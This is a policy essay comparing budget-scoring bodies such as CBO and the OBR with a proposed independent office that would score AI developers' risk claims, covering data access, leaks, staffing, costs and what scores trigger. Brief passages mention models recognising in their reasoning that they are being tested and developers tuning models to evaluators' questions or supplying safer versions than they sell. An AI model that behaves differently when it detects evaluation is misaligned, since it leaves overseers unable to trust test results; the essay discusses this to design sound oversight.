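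The arrangement that seems most promising divides the work much as Congress did after *Bowsher*. An office under Congress would publish the score, and an executive agency would decide what to do about it. The law could require the agency to respond in writing within, say, 30 days and to explain why any figure of its own differed. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so it would probably uphold a duty to give reasons. It would probably strike down a requirement to adopt the office's number, because Congress's official would then be making the decision again. A president could still get the decision he wanted from the agency, but he couldn't keep the public from seeing an estimate that contradicted it.

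Congress would have to consider whether the office could suggest safeguards as well as score them. A ban on considering alternatives, like the one on Britain's OBR, would be a poor fit because it would stop the office from estimating how far the risk would fall if the developer halved the share of attempts that got through its safeguards. That estimate may be the most useful thing the office could provide. By custom, CBO can do this kind of analysis as long as it doesn't recommend any option.

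Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter* or *Bowsher*, so Parliament could give an AI office power over developers and also require a select committee's consent to dismiss its head.

### The existing institutes, and who pays

Neither government has built anything like this yet. The UK AI Security Institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as part of a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Both started without a statute of their own, so they had none of the legal protections that CBO and the OBR now have. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed their emphasis, and neither needed a vote in the legislature to do so. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June.

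This has some advantages. Both governments created their institutes within months, and an institute inside a department can work with the security services more easily than an outside body. Developers may also be more willing to share a model voluntarily with testers who don't publish a verdict on the company's claims. But ministers who can change an institute's purpose so easily can also tell it to stop estimating a risk, and the public might not find out.

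Developers could fund an independent office instead, since they have plenty of money and would benefit from a trusted score, but their funding could bias the scores. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating, which gave the agencies a reason to rate generously. Private verifiers of AI companies, such as those California's SB 813 would designate, could have the same incentive if developers chose and paid them.

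A compulsory levy is safer than voluntary contributions because a company can't withdraw its payment after a bad result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is required by law to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Far fewer companies would pay an AI levy. If five developers shared the cost of a $50 million office equally, each would pay $10 million, and one company's bankruptcy or move abroad would cut the office's budget by a fifth. A fee for each model scored would be worse, since the office would earn more when companies released more models.

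Congress or Parliament could avoid both problems by charging developers based on their training spending, paying the proceeds into general government funds, and giving the office a fixed budget for several years, adjusted for inflation as Ireland's is. The office's funding would then not depend on how much the levy raised.

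## Access to data and the duty to keep it secret

Most of the information a scoring office needs belongs to the people whose policies it scores. CBO and the OBR have a legal right to government data, but neither can punish a department that withholds it.

### What the two offices can demand

Section 9 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) access, "at any reasonable time", to all the government information it reasonably needs for its work. Officials must also give it any help or explanation it reasonably thinks necessary. The duty to explain matters because a department can hand over a spreadsheet without mentioning that an important assumption has recently changed. According to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), the OBR was already working this way, so the Act mostly turned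 existing practice into a legal right.

The right covers only what ministers and departments hold, so the OBR can't use it to question a bank or an oil company. The 2011 Act also makes the right subject to any other law that restricts disclosure.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has a similar right under its founding statute of 1974, which requires executive agencies to supply any material CBO's director considers necessary. *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) explains that in practice analysts often just ask for the data. Officials may pass these requests up through several layers of approval, and CBO found that delays were more common when it was estimating the cost of a policy the agency opposed.

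For sensitive records, such as the rebates drug makers pay to Medicare plans, CBO usually signs a formal agreement with the agency. CBO had more than 20 of these agreements in force in 2021. Drafting one took between 5 and 60 hours of CBO staff time, but the wait for a signed agreement ranged from less than a month to five years in extreme cases. Analysts therefore used restricted data mostly for long or recurring projects and relied on other sources when Congress wanted an answer quickly.

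Part of the trouble was that the 1974 law exempted material whose disclosure would break another law. According to House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act*, CBO often had to convince agencies that giving it companies' confidential data didn't count as releasing the data to the public. Later laws had also unintentionally narrowed its access.

The *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 September, removed the exemption. Agencies must now supply material with or without a written agreement, provided CBO protects its confidentiality to the same standard the law sets for the agency. A later law can limit CBO's right to this material only by referring to that right specifically. The companion *Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act* (2024), enacted two days later, dealt with agencies' disclosure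 of personal records to CBO. CBO's employees face the same penalties for leaking data as the staff of the agency that supplied it.

The new law may not help CBO much in a serious dispute. In his *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024), Biden wrote that he understood it to preserve the usual negotiation between Congress and the executive over classified and privileged information. The law sets no penalty for an agency that refuses a request. It also gives CBO a right to material, but whether that includes talking to the people who run a programme is less clear than it is for the OBR.

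### The Golden Dome estimate

Golden Dome is a planned American missile defence system that grew out of an executive order President Trump issued in January 2025. In August 2026 David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security analysis, said the Pentagon office running it had refused CBO's repeated requests for a briefing. "I know nothing about what they're actually building," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026).

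CBO had published an estimate in May anyway. The Pentagon had not said in detail what it would deploy, so the analysts costed the executive order much as they would a bill. They designed a "notional" system with the capabilities the order called for, including four layers of interceptors, one of them in space. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of developing, deploying and operating it for 20 years at about $1.2 trillion. The official figure was $185 billion over about a decade, up from Trump's original $175 billion.

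General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, objected that CBO was not estimating what he was building, and CBO agreed. Mosher told a Senate hearing on 29 September that CBO had not costed the Pentagon's system "at all" and that the real cost could be higher or lower, MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports. Mosher had said in August that a briefing was unlikely to change the estimate, because CBO's task was to cost the order.

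Much of the gap between the two figures seems to come from the space-based interceptors. Defense One (2026) quotes CBO's finding that without them the 20-year cost would drop to $448 billion. That averages about $22 billion a year, compared with $18.5 billion for the Pentagon's figure. The comparison is crude, because purchases come early and running costs come late, and CBO suspects the Pentagon may be counting on money from other accounts. But it suggests that knowing how many of these interceptors the Pentagon plans to buy would help most in settling the argument. Guetlein has told lawmakers that one kind won't go into production unless it is affordable.

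Withholding the plans also made the score easier to dismiss. Senator Deb Fischer, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, called CBO's analysis unrealistic but attributed this to the lack of a clear understanding of the system, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. Other members of Congress blamed the Pentagon. The *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program* (2026), released by Representative Don Beyer's office in June, pointed out that the Pentagon had helped cause the inaccuracy it was complaining about.

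*Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that CBO finally got a briefing five days before the September hearing. It is hard to know why the Pentagon changed its mind. But if CBO had waited for the data before publishing, Congress would have had only the Pentagon's own figure all summer.

### What other offices did about missing data

After Canada's government announced large spending cuts in its 2012 budget, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, asked departments for details, and many didn't provide them. Page, from whom the opposition leader, Thomas Mulcair, had requested an analysis, asked the Federal Court to rule on whether his mandate entitled him to the information. In April 2013, a month after Page's term ended, the judge dismissed the case because he considered the questions hypothetical. But he rejected the argument that only Parliament could settle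 such disputes, which left the way open for a later case.

Page spent months on a court case that produced no data. Since the 2017 reform, an officer who doesn't get free or timely access can notify the Speakers of both chambers or a parliamentary committee. This is quicker than a lawsuit, but a majority government can ignore the notice.

An OBR review published in October 2024 found that the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion in net pressures on departments' budgets and had not told the forecasters before that year's March Budget. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, said the law required the Treasury to disclose them. Nobody was fined, but the Treasury agreed to share more of its own assessment of departments' spending in future.

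### The leak at the OBR and the intrusion at CBO

An office that receives confidential data also has to protect it, along with its own unpublished conclusions. On 26 November 2025, anyone who guessed its web address could read the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* for 38 minutes before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her Budget speech. The document contained the main tax measures and the headroom figure. Reuters reported the contents within minutes, and bond prices and the pound moved before she spoke.

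The OBR had uploaded the document early to have it ready to publish. It expected the file to stay hidden, but a WordPress plug-in on its website gave the file a public address that needed no password, and nobody had set up the server to block direct requests. The address followed the same pattern as the previous forecast's, so anyone could find the file by changing the month in the old address.

The OBR's non-executive members investigated with help from Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and found no sign of a hostile attack or insider help. Visitors had opened the document 43 times from 32 internet addresses. Somebody had also opened the March 2025 forecast early, so the weakness already existed then. The investigators called the early release the worst failure in the OBR's 15 years and placed ultimate responsibility with its leadership over that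 whole period. Hughes resigned on 1 December, the day the findings came out, saying he wanted the OBR to be able to move on quickly.

The OBR lost its chair over a website setting, even though no official had leaked a secret and the economic analysis was sound. Any small office that spends most of its money on economists or engineers could fail in the same way.

CBO had a different kind of breach in the same month. Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* (2025) describes an intrusion by suspected foreign actors that, according to public reports, potentially exposed CBO's communications with congressional offices and some of its cost estimates and analyses. CBO confirmed the incident and said it had contained it and added monitoring. An intruder who read those messages might have learned what members of Congress were considering before they had told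 anyone else. The Data Foundation, which promotes the use of government data, noted that the breach came just over a year after Congress gave CBO much wider access to sensitive records.

### What an AI office would need to see

In the misuse example, the office estimated each factor itself, which it could not have done well from a system card. To measure how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, it would need the model before release, including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. To measure how many attempts get past the safeguards, it would need the version that customers will use and records of how the filters perform on every channel. Incident logs would help it estimate the number of attempts.

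Scoring a loss-of-control claim would require full transcripts of the developer's tests, including the model's written reasoning. A transcript may show that the model recognised it was being tested, for example by working out that nobody will act on its answers, which a summary of scores can't show.

The office would also want the developer's internal risk estimates, because they would show what "very low" meant to the people who chose the words. Developers' best argument for refusing would be that employees who know outsiders will read their guesses may stop writing them down or choose safer numbers. Governments make the same argument for keeping internal advice secret, and Canada's law keeps cabinet secrets from its budget officer. The office could reduce the problem by asking only for the estimates that went into the published rating, and not for private messages.

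A right to ask for information would not be enough, because an office can't ask about facts it doesn't know exist, as the OBR discovered in 2024. Similarly, no outside reviewer could have known to ask about Anthropic's switched-off bioweapon filters before the company disclosed them. Developers would need a standing duty to tell the office about any fact that makes a published risk claim materially wrong.

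### What outsiders can get now

| Source of access | What outsiders can get | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with third-party evaluators such as METR | Whatever the agreement covers, which has included private data and time inside the company | No legal penalty |
| Voluntary testing by the British and American government institutes | Models, often before release | No legal penalty |
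| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer's terms allow | The company breaks a public pledge |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and access to the model, including its source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

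Voluntary arrangements have sometimes given evaluators more access than any American state requires. METR's researcher spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside, while neither California nor New York gives officials a right to run a model. But the company decides what the evaluator sees and sometimes whether it may publish. Embedded evaluators may see more than anyone else, but they would be of limited use to a scorer if their terms stopped them from reporting a number the company disliked.

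An office could build on one provision of California's law, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the office found a claim to be false, it could pass its evidence to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law.

The European Commission's powers come closest to the OBR's. Its AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses the threat of fines. It collects the information to enforce the law, must protect trade secrets, and is not obliged to publish its own estimate of a risk. The EU could set up a scoring office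 at fairly low cost by giving it access to what the Commission already collects.

### Trade secrets, stolen models and dangerous detail

CBO uses confidential data on drug rebates but publishes only the totals, which shows that an office can use companies' secrets without revealing them. An AI office would find secrecy harder because it would score one company's model at a time and could not combine figures from several companies. But it wouldn't need to reveal much. Reporting that one attempt in ten gets past a model's safeguards would embarrass the developer without telling competitors how it trained the model or built its filters.

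Congress would want to say what the office may publish before the first developer sends it anything, because the government could owe compensation if it promised to keep trade secrets confidential and then disclosed them. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property, in a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. Monsanto had no claim to compensation, however, for the disclosure of data it submitted when the law already allowed that disclosure.

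Protecting the model itself is a bigger problem. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. If the office kept its own copy, thieves would have a second place to steal it from, and the incidents at the OBR and CBO are good reasons not to make small public bodies store weights. The office could instead run its tests on the developer's machines. CBO already examines some restricted data through other agencies' systems rather than keeping a copy.

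If the office works on the developer's machines, the developer could see which questions the office asks and train the next model to do well on them. The developer could also give the office a safer version than the one it sells. A separate, locked-down system on the developer's premises would reduce some of these problems if the office controlled the test records and could compare the model's behaviour with that of the version customers get. This would be slower and more expensive than giving the office a login, but easier to defend than a government copy of every leading model.

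Some findings would be dangerous to publish even if they contained no company secrets. An attacker could learn from a report, for example, which step of making a weapon a model helps with most. The office could publish the probability and the general reason for it, and share the method only with readers who have security clearance. If it found a way around the safeguards, it could give the developer a set time to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Secrecy would make the score harder for outsiders to check, so the office should have to justify each omission to somebody other than the developer.

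An AI scoring office would also need rules on the timing of its reports. A bad score could move a publicly traded developer's share price, so someone could make a lot of money from a leak like the one the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had. The OBR's *Memorandum of understanding* has a section on who may see its reports before publication. An AI office would need similar rules that let the developer check a draft for secrets and factual errors but not delay publication indefinitely or rewrite the conclusions.

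### When a developer refuses

Fines deter a company only if they are large enough to notice. For a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, the maximum under California's law for one violation, $1 million, is about ten minutes' revenue, so a company with something to hide might willingly pay it. The EU's maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. An American scoring office under Congress would probably need a court or an executive agency to impose the fine.

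The office could also penalise a refusal within the score. In the misuse example, it estimated that 10% of attempts get past the safeguards. If the developer wouldn't let it test them, it could assume that all of them do:

20 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.02, or 1 in 50 a year

That is ten times the office's original score of 1 in 500. If the developer then let the office test its safeguards, and the tests confirmed its claim that only 2% of attempts get through, the score would fall to 1 in 2,500. A developer with good safeguards would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, and one with useless safeguards could not improve its score by refusing.

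The drawback is that 1 in 50 is not the office's real opinion. A scorer that aims for the middle of the range would damage its reputation by publishing a deliberately harsh number as an estimate, and the developer would reply, as Guetlein did, that the office hadn't scored the real system. The office could avoid this by publishing both figures, "1 in 500 on the evidence available, and 1 in 50 if the untested safeguards do nothing", under a rule it had announced before anyone refused. Readers, unlike the Pentagon's critics, would know which missing test would bring the two numbers together.

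The office can't use a harsh assumption to penalize a developer for concealing something the office doesn't know exists. Large fines are better reserved for such concealment and for false information, because when a company openly refuses to provide data, the office can at least publish that fact.

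## Staff, budgets and turnaround times

An office also needs enough people to turn its data into scores, and fiscal offices are small. In March 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had 274 staff. Its director expected the number to fall to about 268 that year (Swagel, 2026, *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had 55, up from 49 a year earlier (*Annual report and accounts 2025-26*, 2026). The Dutch CPB, which has a broader mandate, has well over 100. Ireland's Fiscal Advisory Council has five part-time members and a secretariat of fewer than ten people.

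CBO received $74.75 million for 2026 and has asked for $76.3 million for 2027, which would let it grow to 285 staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows that a House committee approved the full amount in May, in a bill that would cut the budget of GAO, the spending auditor, by a quarter. The full House had not voted on the bill by the end of July.

The OBR's budget is £6.37 million a year, fixed in cash terms until 2027–28. This makes planning easier, but the OBR's staff costs rose by 5.9% in 2025–26. If they rose at that rate for two more years and other spending stayed the same, the OBR would overshoot its budget by about £0.2 million in 2027–28, roughly the cost of employing two or three people.

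### Cost estimates per head

CBO published 975 cost estimates in 2025, or 3.6 per employee. Of these, 779 were for authorizing bills, which create or change programmes, and 196 were for appropriation bills.

The figure is misleading because CBO's staff do a lot of other work. In 2025 they answered thousands of informal requests, produced 112 reports and other publications, and maintained the budget and economic projections behind every score. Some are editors, lawyers or IT specialists who never write an estimate. If 100 people wrote all the estimates, each would produce nearly ten a year. The figure also counts a bill that costs almost nothing the same as one that changes health insurance for millions of people.

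The figure makes CBO look better than it should in one respect, because it leaves out the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who estimate most tax provisions. A similar calculation for the OBR would be even less useful, because officials in the tax and welfare departments draft the costings that its 55 staff check.

### How small offices keep up

CBO lets Congress decide whose work comes first. By law its main job is to help the two Budget Committees, and it also gives priority to the committees for taxes and appropriations. Individual members get help when time allows. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) records that after a hearing in November 2025, Representative Buddy Carter asked the director to commit to prioritizing a score of his bill on access to cancer therapies. A bill without a score is harder to bring to a vote, so whoever sets CBO's priorities has some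 influence over which bills pass.

Informal estimates save time because they can be narrow. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), members most often ask how a proposal would affect mandatory spending, and analysts usually reply by phone or email. CBO has also hired more assistant analysts, who move between subjects when demand for one topic surges.

Both offices also rely on work done elsewhere, which can limit their own analysis. CBO used to get data on the incomes of student loan borrowers from the Department of Education. In 2024 the department began receiving some of this information directly from the Internal Revenue Service. That made it federal tax information, which CBO has no legal authority to see. Swagel told Congress that from spring 2026 this would significantly reduce CBO's ability to analyse student aid, and that restoring access would require changing the tax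 code.

The OBR buys its IT, payroll and accounting services from the Treasury, and the two jointly own its main economic model. The OBR has relied on the Treasury even more since the early release of its November 2025 forecast, and the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. The OBR's non-executive members wrote that running a separate website had once seemed important for showing independence, but that a small organisation could not efficiently keep up with hackers. Critics can now point to the OBR's reliance on the department it checks.

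After the 2025 intrusion, CBO expected to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, nearly a tenth of its budget. Congress provided some extra money for this, but not enough to cover rising payroll costs too, so CBO had to reduce its staff.

### Complaints about delay

Members of Congress have complained about CBO's speed for years. The National Taxpayers Union reported in 2024 that legislators worried about whether CBO's reports were timely. In November 2025, members pressed Swagel for more timely baseline updates, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025).

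CBO (2026) says that in nearly all cases it completes a cost estimate before a bill reaches the floor. Complaints about delays could also be right, because that statement covers only bills that got as far as a vote. A member whose bill never left committee may have waited months for an informal answer. A baseline update can also be late even if every cost estimate is on time.

Congress causes some of the delay. In *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, written for the research arm of National Taxpayers Union, Brady blames late appropriations and the habit of bundling legislation into huge bills. He adds that CBO doesn't get the data behind the President's budget until the budget is public. Although the organisation favours lower spending, Brady recommends giving CBO the resources to match its workload.

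Extra funding doesn't always go toward faster scores. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $75.8 million for 2026, partly to hire two people who would speed up cost estimates and informal help. CBO received about $1 million less. Of the 11 new posts in the 2027 request, CBO describes only one as improving the responsiveness and transparency of cost estimates, while three are for cybersecurity and IT.

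### The bodies that test AI models

The public figures for AI evaluators are patchy and become outdated quickly, so these are only rough comparisons:

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A few dozen in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
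| METR | About 30 in 2025 | $17 million from one group of donors in 2024, for several years' work |

The British institute has about ten times the OBR's budget but only two or three times its staff. Part of the extra money pays for computing, research grants and higher salaries. The institute's size doesn't show how many risk claims it could score, because it also does research and advises the government. METR's work is closer to that of a scoring office, and it is smaller than the OBR.

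These bodies face a faster timetable than any fiscal office. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead on its index of model capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held its place for about seven weeks. The OBR requires at least ten weeks' notice to produce a forecast, so an office working at that pace would often publish its score after another model had taken the lead. When METR published its November review of Anthropic, the company had already released newer models than the ones the review covered.

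Scores for older models would still be useful, because companies keep selling those models and people keep finding ways around their safeguards. But the office would need a way to say how much of an old score applies to a new model.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Hiring more people to run the same tests wouldn't fix this, because someone has to write longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them to get human times for comparison.

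If an office had three people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting about 40 hours, the attempts would take about 6,000 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work, before anyone had tested a model. If models' time horizons then doubled, the same number of tasks at twice the length would take about 12,000 hours. CBO also has to update its models, but its method for estimating food assistance doesn't stop working when recipients become more capable.

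### Pay, and hiring from the companies

The OBR's non-executive members say it has to recruit economists of the highest quality from a small pool, on salaries that can't match the private sector's. Median pay at the OBR is £61,344, and 15.9% of staff left in 2025–26. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly the salary of a member of the OBR's ruling committee. AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times that, plus shares.

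An AI scoring office would struggle to hire people who know how developers train and test models, and many of its hires would come from those developers. The Congressional Budget Office enforces strict rules against financial conflicts of interest. An AI office would need the same rules, but new hires may hold shares in private companies that are hard to sell. Recusal is a poor alternative when there are only a handful of developers to score, because an employee recused from one may miss a fifth of the office's work.

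Staff may also soften a score if they hope to work next for the company they are scoring. If an office of 55 had the OBR's turnover, about nine people would leave each year. The office could pay departing scorers to wait before joining a developer. Paying four of them £145,000 each to wait a year would cost £580,000, which is almost a tenth of the OBR's budget but less than the cost of matching what developers pay.

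Whoever approves these moves should have no stake in the scores. When Richard Hughes left as chair of the OBR, his contract required him to get approval for his next job from the Treasury's most senior official. An AI office could instead give the decision to an ethics body outside both the office and the industry.

### The cost of computing

An economist can rerun a costing on a laptop, but testing an AI agent on long tasks can be expensive. Suppose an office gives a model 200 tasks, repeats each one ten times, and pays $50 for each attempt:

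200 × 10 × $50 = $100,000

Evaluating ten models would cost $1 million, most of what the OBR spends in a year on everything except staff. Testing safeguards by hand would cost extra.

Developers could supply the computing for free. METR has accepted free access and computing credits, but no payment for its evaluations, which is reasonable for a nonprofit that depends on companies' cooperation. A public office would be safer with a legal right to free access, because a company could otherwise threaten to withdraw it after a bad score.

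### How many scores an office could produce

Suppose half of an office's staff work on scores and the rest build tests, manage the office, protect its data and publish its reports. Suppose also that each person works 44 weeks a year, and that a full score of one threat from one model takes six people ten weeks, or 60 person-weeks. An office of 55 would then have 55 × 0.5 × 44 = 1,210 person-weeks for scoring, enough for about 20 scores a year. An office of 275 could produce about 100.

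The effort per score is the weakest assumption, and halving or doubling it has a large effect:

| Effort per score | Office of 55 | Office of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 person-weeks | 40 scores a year | 200 |
| 60 person-weeks | 20 | 100 |
| 120 person-weeks | 10 | 50 |

METR's record suggests that the table may be optimistic. METR published at least four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. If it still had about 30 staff, an office of 55 working at the same rate per person would publish about seven reviews a year. But METR also did a lot of other work that year, and it had to negotiate access that an office with legal powers could demand.

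Epoch AI's count implies about seven new leading models a year. Scoring each on the four threats in Anthropic's assessment would take 28 scores a year, more than an office of 55 staff could produce at 60 person-weeks per score. Covering five developers that each release four models a year would take 80 scores and about 220 staff.

Reusing work would considerably reduce the staff needed. The office could do a full score of each developer's four threats once a year and update it for the developer's other three models, with each update taking a quarter of the effort of a full score. This would take 2,100 person-weeks, or about 95 staff. An update would be riskier than a full score, because the office might not notice that a new model fails in a different way.

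More staff would not necessarily make any single score faster, especially when a trial needs volunteers to spend weeks learning a laboratory procedure. The office would have to start before a model's release, giving the developer confidential preliminary estimates as CBO does for committees. It would also need a rule for what to score first. A law could give priority to models that may have crossed a capability threshold, then to claims where the office's last score differed most from the developer's.

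## What a score can trigger

Neither the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) nor the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility can stop a policy, so a score can arrive on time and still change nothing. Congress can use CBO's estimates to enforce its budget rules but doesn't have to. A score has consequences only if a rule refers to it or people outside government act on it.

### Rules that use CBO's numbers

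In Congress the usual mechanism is a point of order, an objection that a bill breaks the chamber's rules. A member has to raise it, so a provision that breaks a rule stays in the bill if nobody objects. The best-known points of order come from the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, which applies to reconciliation bills. These are budget bills that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. In 1985 Byrd complained that committees were using reconciliation bills to pass unrelated measures, and he counted 122 such measures in a single bill.

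Under the rule, as Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains, senators can have a provision removed if it:

- doesn't change spending or revenue
- costs money when its committee has missed its budget target
- falls outside the committee's jurisdiction
- has budget effects that are "merely incidental" to its other effects
- adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, without savings elsewhere in the committee's part of the bill
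- changes Social Security's pension or disability programmes

Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Under the test about budget targets, small differences in a score can matter a lot. In 1996 CBO estimated that the Finance Committee's part of a welfare bill would save $35.7 billion in 2002, which was $881 million, or 2.4%, short of its target. As a result, every provision in the committee's part that cost money could be challenged under the rule, and Senator Trent Lott used it to remove some Medicaid spending.

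Under a 1993 precedent, a provision can pass the first test if CBO confirms that it would change spending or revenue, even if CBO can't estimate by how much.

For the tests that depend on totals, the presiding senator relies on the Budget Committee's chair to say which number counts, which gives the chair considerable power. In 2025 Republicans wanted to measure their tax bill against a baseline in which expiring tax cuts continued, while Democrats based their challenges on an estimate under current law, according to the Democrats' account in the Senate Budget Committee's *More provisions violate Byrd Rule in Republicans' One Big Beautiful Bill*.

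### One provision, from score to ruling

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. In 2015 the House passed a reconciliation bill to repeal this "individual mandate". Repealing it and a similar mandate for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years.

Before the Senate debated the bill, its parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, told staff that the repeal failed the "merely incidental" test. She accepted that the savings were large, but thought the effect on the 270 million people the mandate covered was much larger. Republicans then rewrote the provision to keep the mandate and cut the penalties to zero. This would have lost the government $98.6 billion in penalties but reduced spending by more, for a net saving of $130.2 billion.

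The parliamentarian allowed this version, reasoning that penalties are revenue and that reconciliation exists to adjust such amounts, even to zero. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people argued the two versions amounted to the same policy. President Barack Obama vetoed the 2015 bill, but Republicans cut the individual penalty to zero in their 2017 tax law.

The score got the provision considered, but the ruling depended on which part of the tax code the bill changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw money from the Federal Reserve each year, up to 12% of what the Fed spent on its operations in 2009. In 2025 Senate Republicans proposed cutting that limit to zero, which they said would save $6.36 billion, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking would zero out CFPB funding in reconciliation* (2025). The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled against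 it. She then approved a limit of 6.5%, even though it would save less, about $2 billion, Banking Dive reports. She doesn't publish her reasons, so observers could only guess why she allowed one cut and not the other (National Mortgage News' *What the big, beautiful bill now has in store for the CFPB*).

MacDonough's rulings are advisory too, but senators rarely if ever ignore them. In May 2026 she ruled against $1 billion for White House security, part of it connected to President Trump's new ballroom, and Republicans said they would revise the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate parliamentarian deals blow to $1-billion security proposal for White House* (2026). Advice from CBO and the parliamentarian carries weight because the Senate would have to vote openly to set its own rules aside.

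Congress has been less willing to accept automatic cuts to programmes such as Medicare than the removal of one provision from a bill. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the President's budget office (OMB) keeps a running total of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. OMB uses its own estimate of each bill unless Congress tells it to use the Budget Committees' estimate, which normally comes from CBO. If the total is a net cost at the end of the year, OMB must cut a list of programmes that includes Medicare. From 2010 to 2025 Congress postponed, waived or erased these cuts every time they came due.

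### Headroom

The OBR's official forecast constrains a chancellor, who can't replace it with a more convenient number from another office, so no point of order is needed. Headroom fell from £23.6 billion in March 2026 to £15 billion in October, after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and interest rates. The chancellor, John Healey, chose to let it fall, saying "That is what a buffer is for" (Investment Week, 2026).

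His predecessor, Rachel Reeves, had less room. In autumn 2024 the OBR forecast that she would meet the main rule with a margin of £9.9 billion, but in spring 2025 it forecast that she would miss it by £4.1 billion. She announced cuts to welfare and other spending that restored the margin to exactly £9.9 billion. In November 2025 she raised taxes by £26.1 billion a year, partly to pay for more spending, and increased the margin to £21.7 billion, according to the OBR figures in FXStreet's *UK's OBR budget delivers third largest medium term tax increase since 2010* (2025).

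The £14 billion forecast change that led to the welfare cuts was smaller than a typical revision. Since the pandemic, the OBR has on average revised its forecast of borrowing in the third year by £18 billion, before counting new policies. Since 2010, the median gap between its three-year-ahead forecasts and the outcomes has been £34 billion. By 2029–30 the government will be collecting well over £1 trillion in tax, so an error of a little more than 1% in the tax forecast would wipe out the current £15 billion margin.

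The OBR also publishes the probability that the government will meet the rule, which is a better guide than headroom. It fell only from 59% in November 2025 to 56% in October 2026, while headroom fell by almost a third. A headline about the three-point fall would be duller than "headroom slashed" but more accurate. Raising the probability to 70% would take a surplus of about £50 billion.

### The mini-budget of September 2022

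On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of an expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. He published no OBR forecast, although the OBR had sent him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it. He could decline the offer because the law required two forecasts a year but not one for every large announcement.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar the following Monday. The interest rate investors demanded on 30-year government bonds, or gilts, rose from below 4% to about 5% in less than a week. The Bank of England had to buy gilts to calm the market. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation six days later.

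It is hard to say how much of this the missing forecast caused. Interest rates were already rising in other countries. A forecast would have clarified the cost of the tax cuts but not reduced it. Many pension funds had invested in gilts with borrowed money and had to sell when prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to this selling.

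On 10 October Kwarteng brought the OBR's forecast forward by more than three weeks, but long-term gilt yields still rose. On 17 October his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts, and yields fell sharply. The comparison is imperfect, because on 10 October investors were also worried that the Bank would soon stop buying gilts. But it suggests that they objected mainly to the policy, and that refusing a forecast made them trust it even less.

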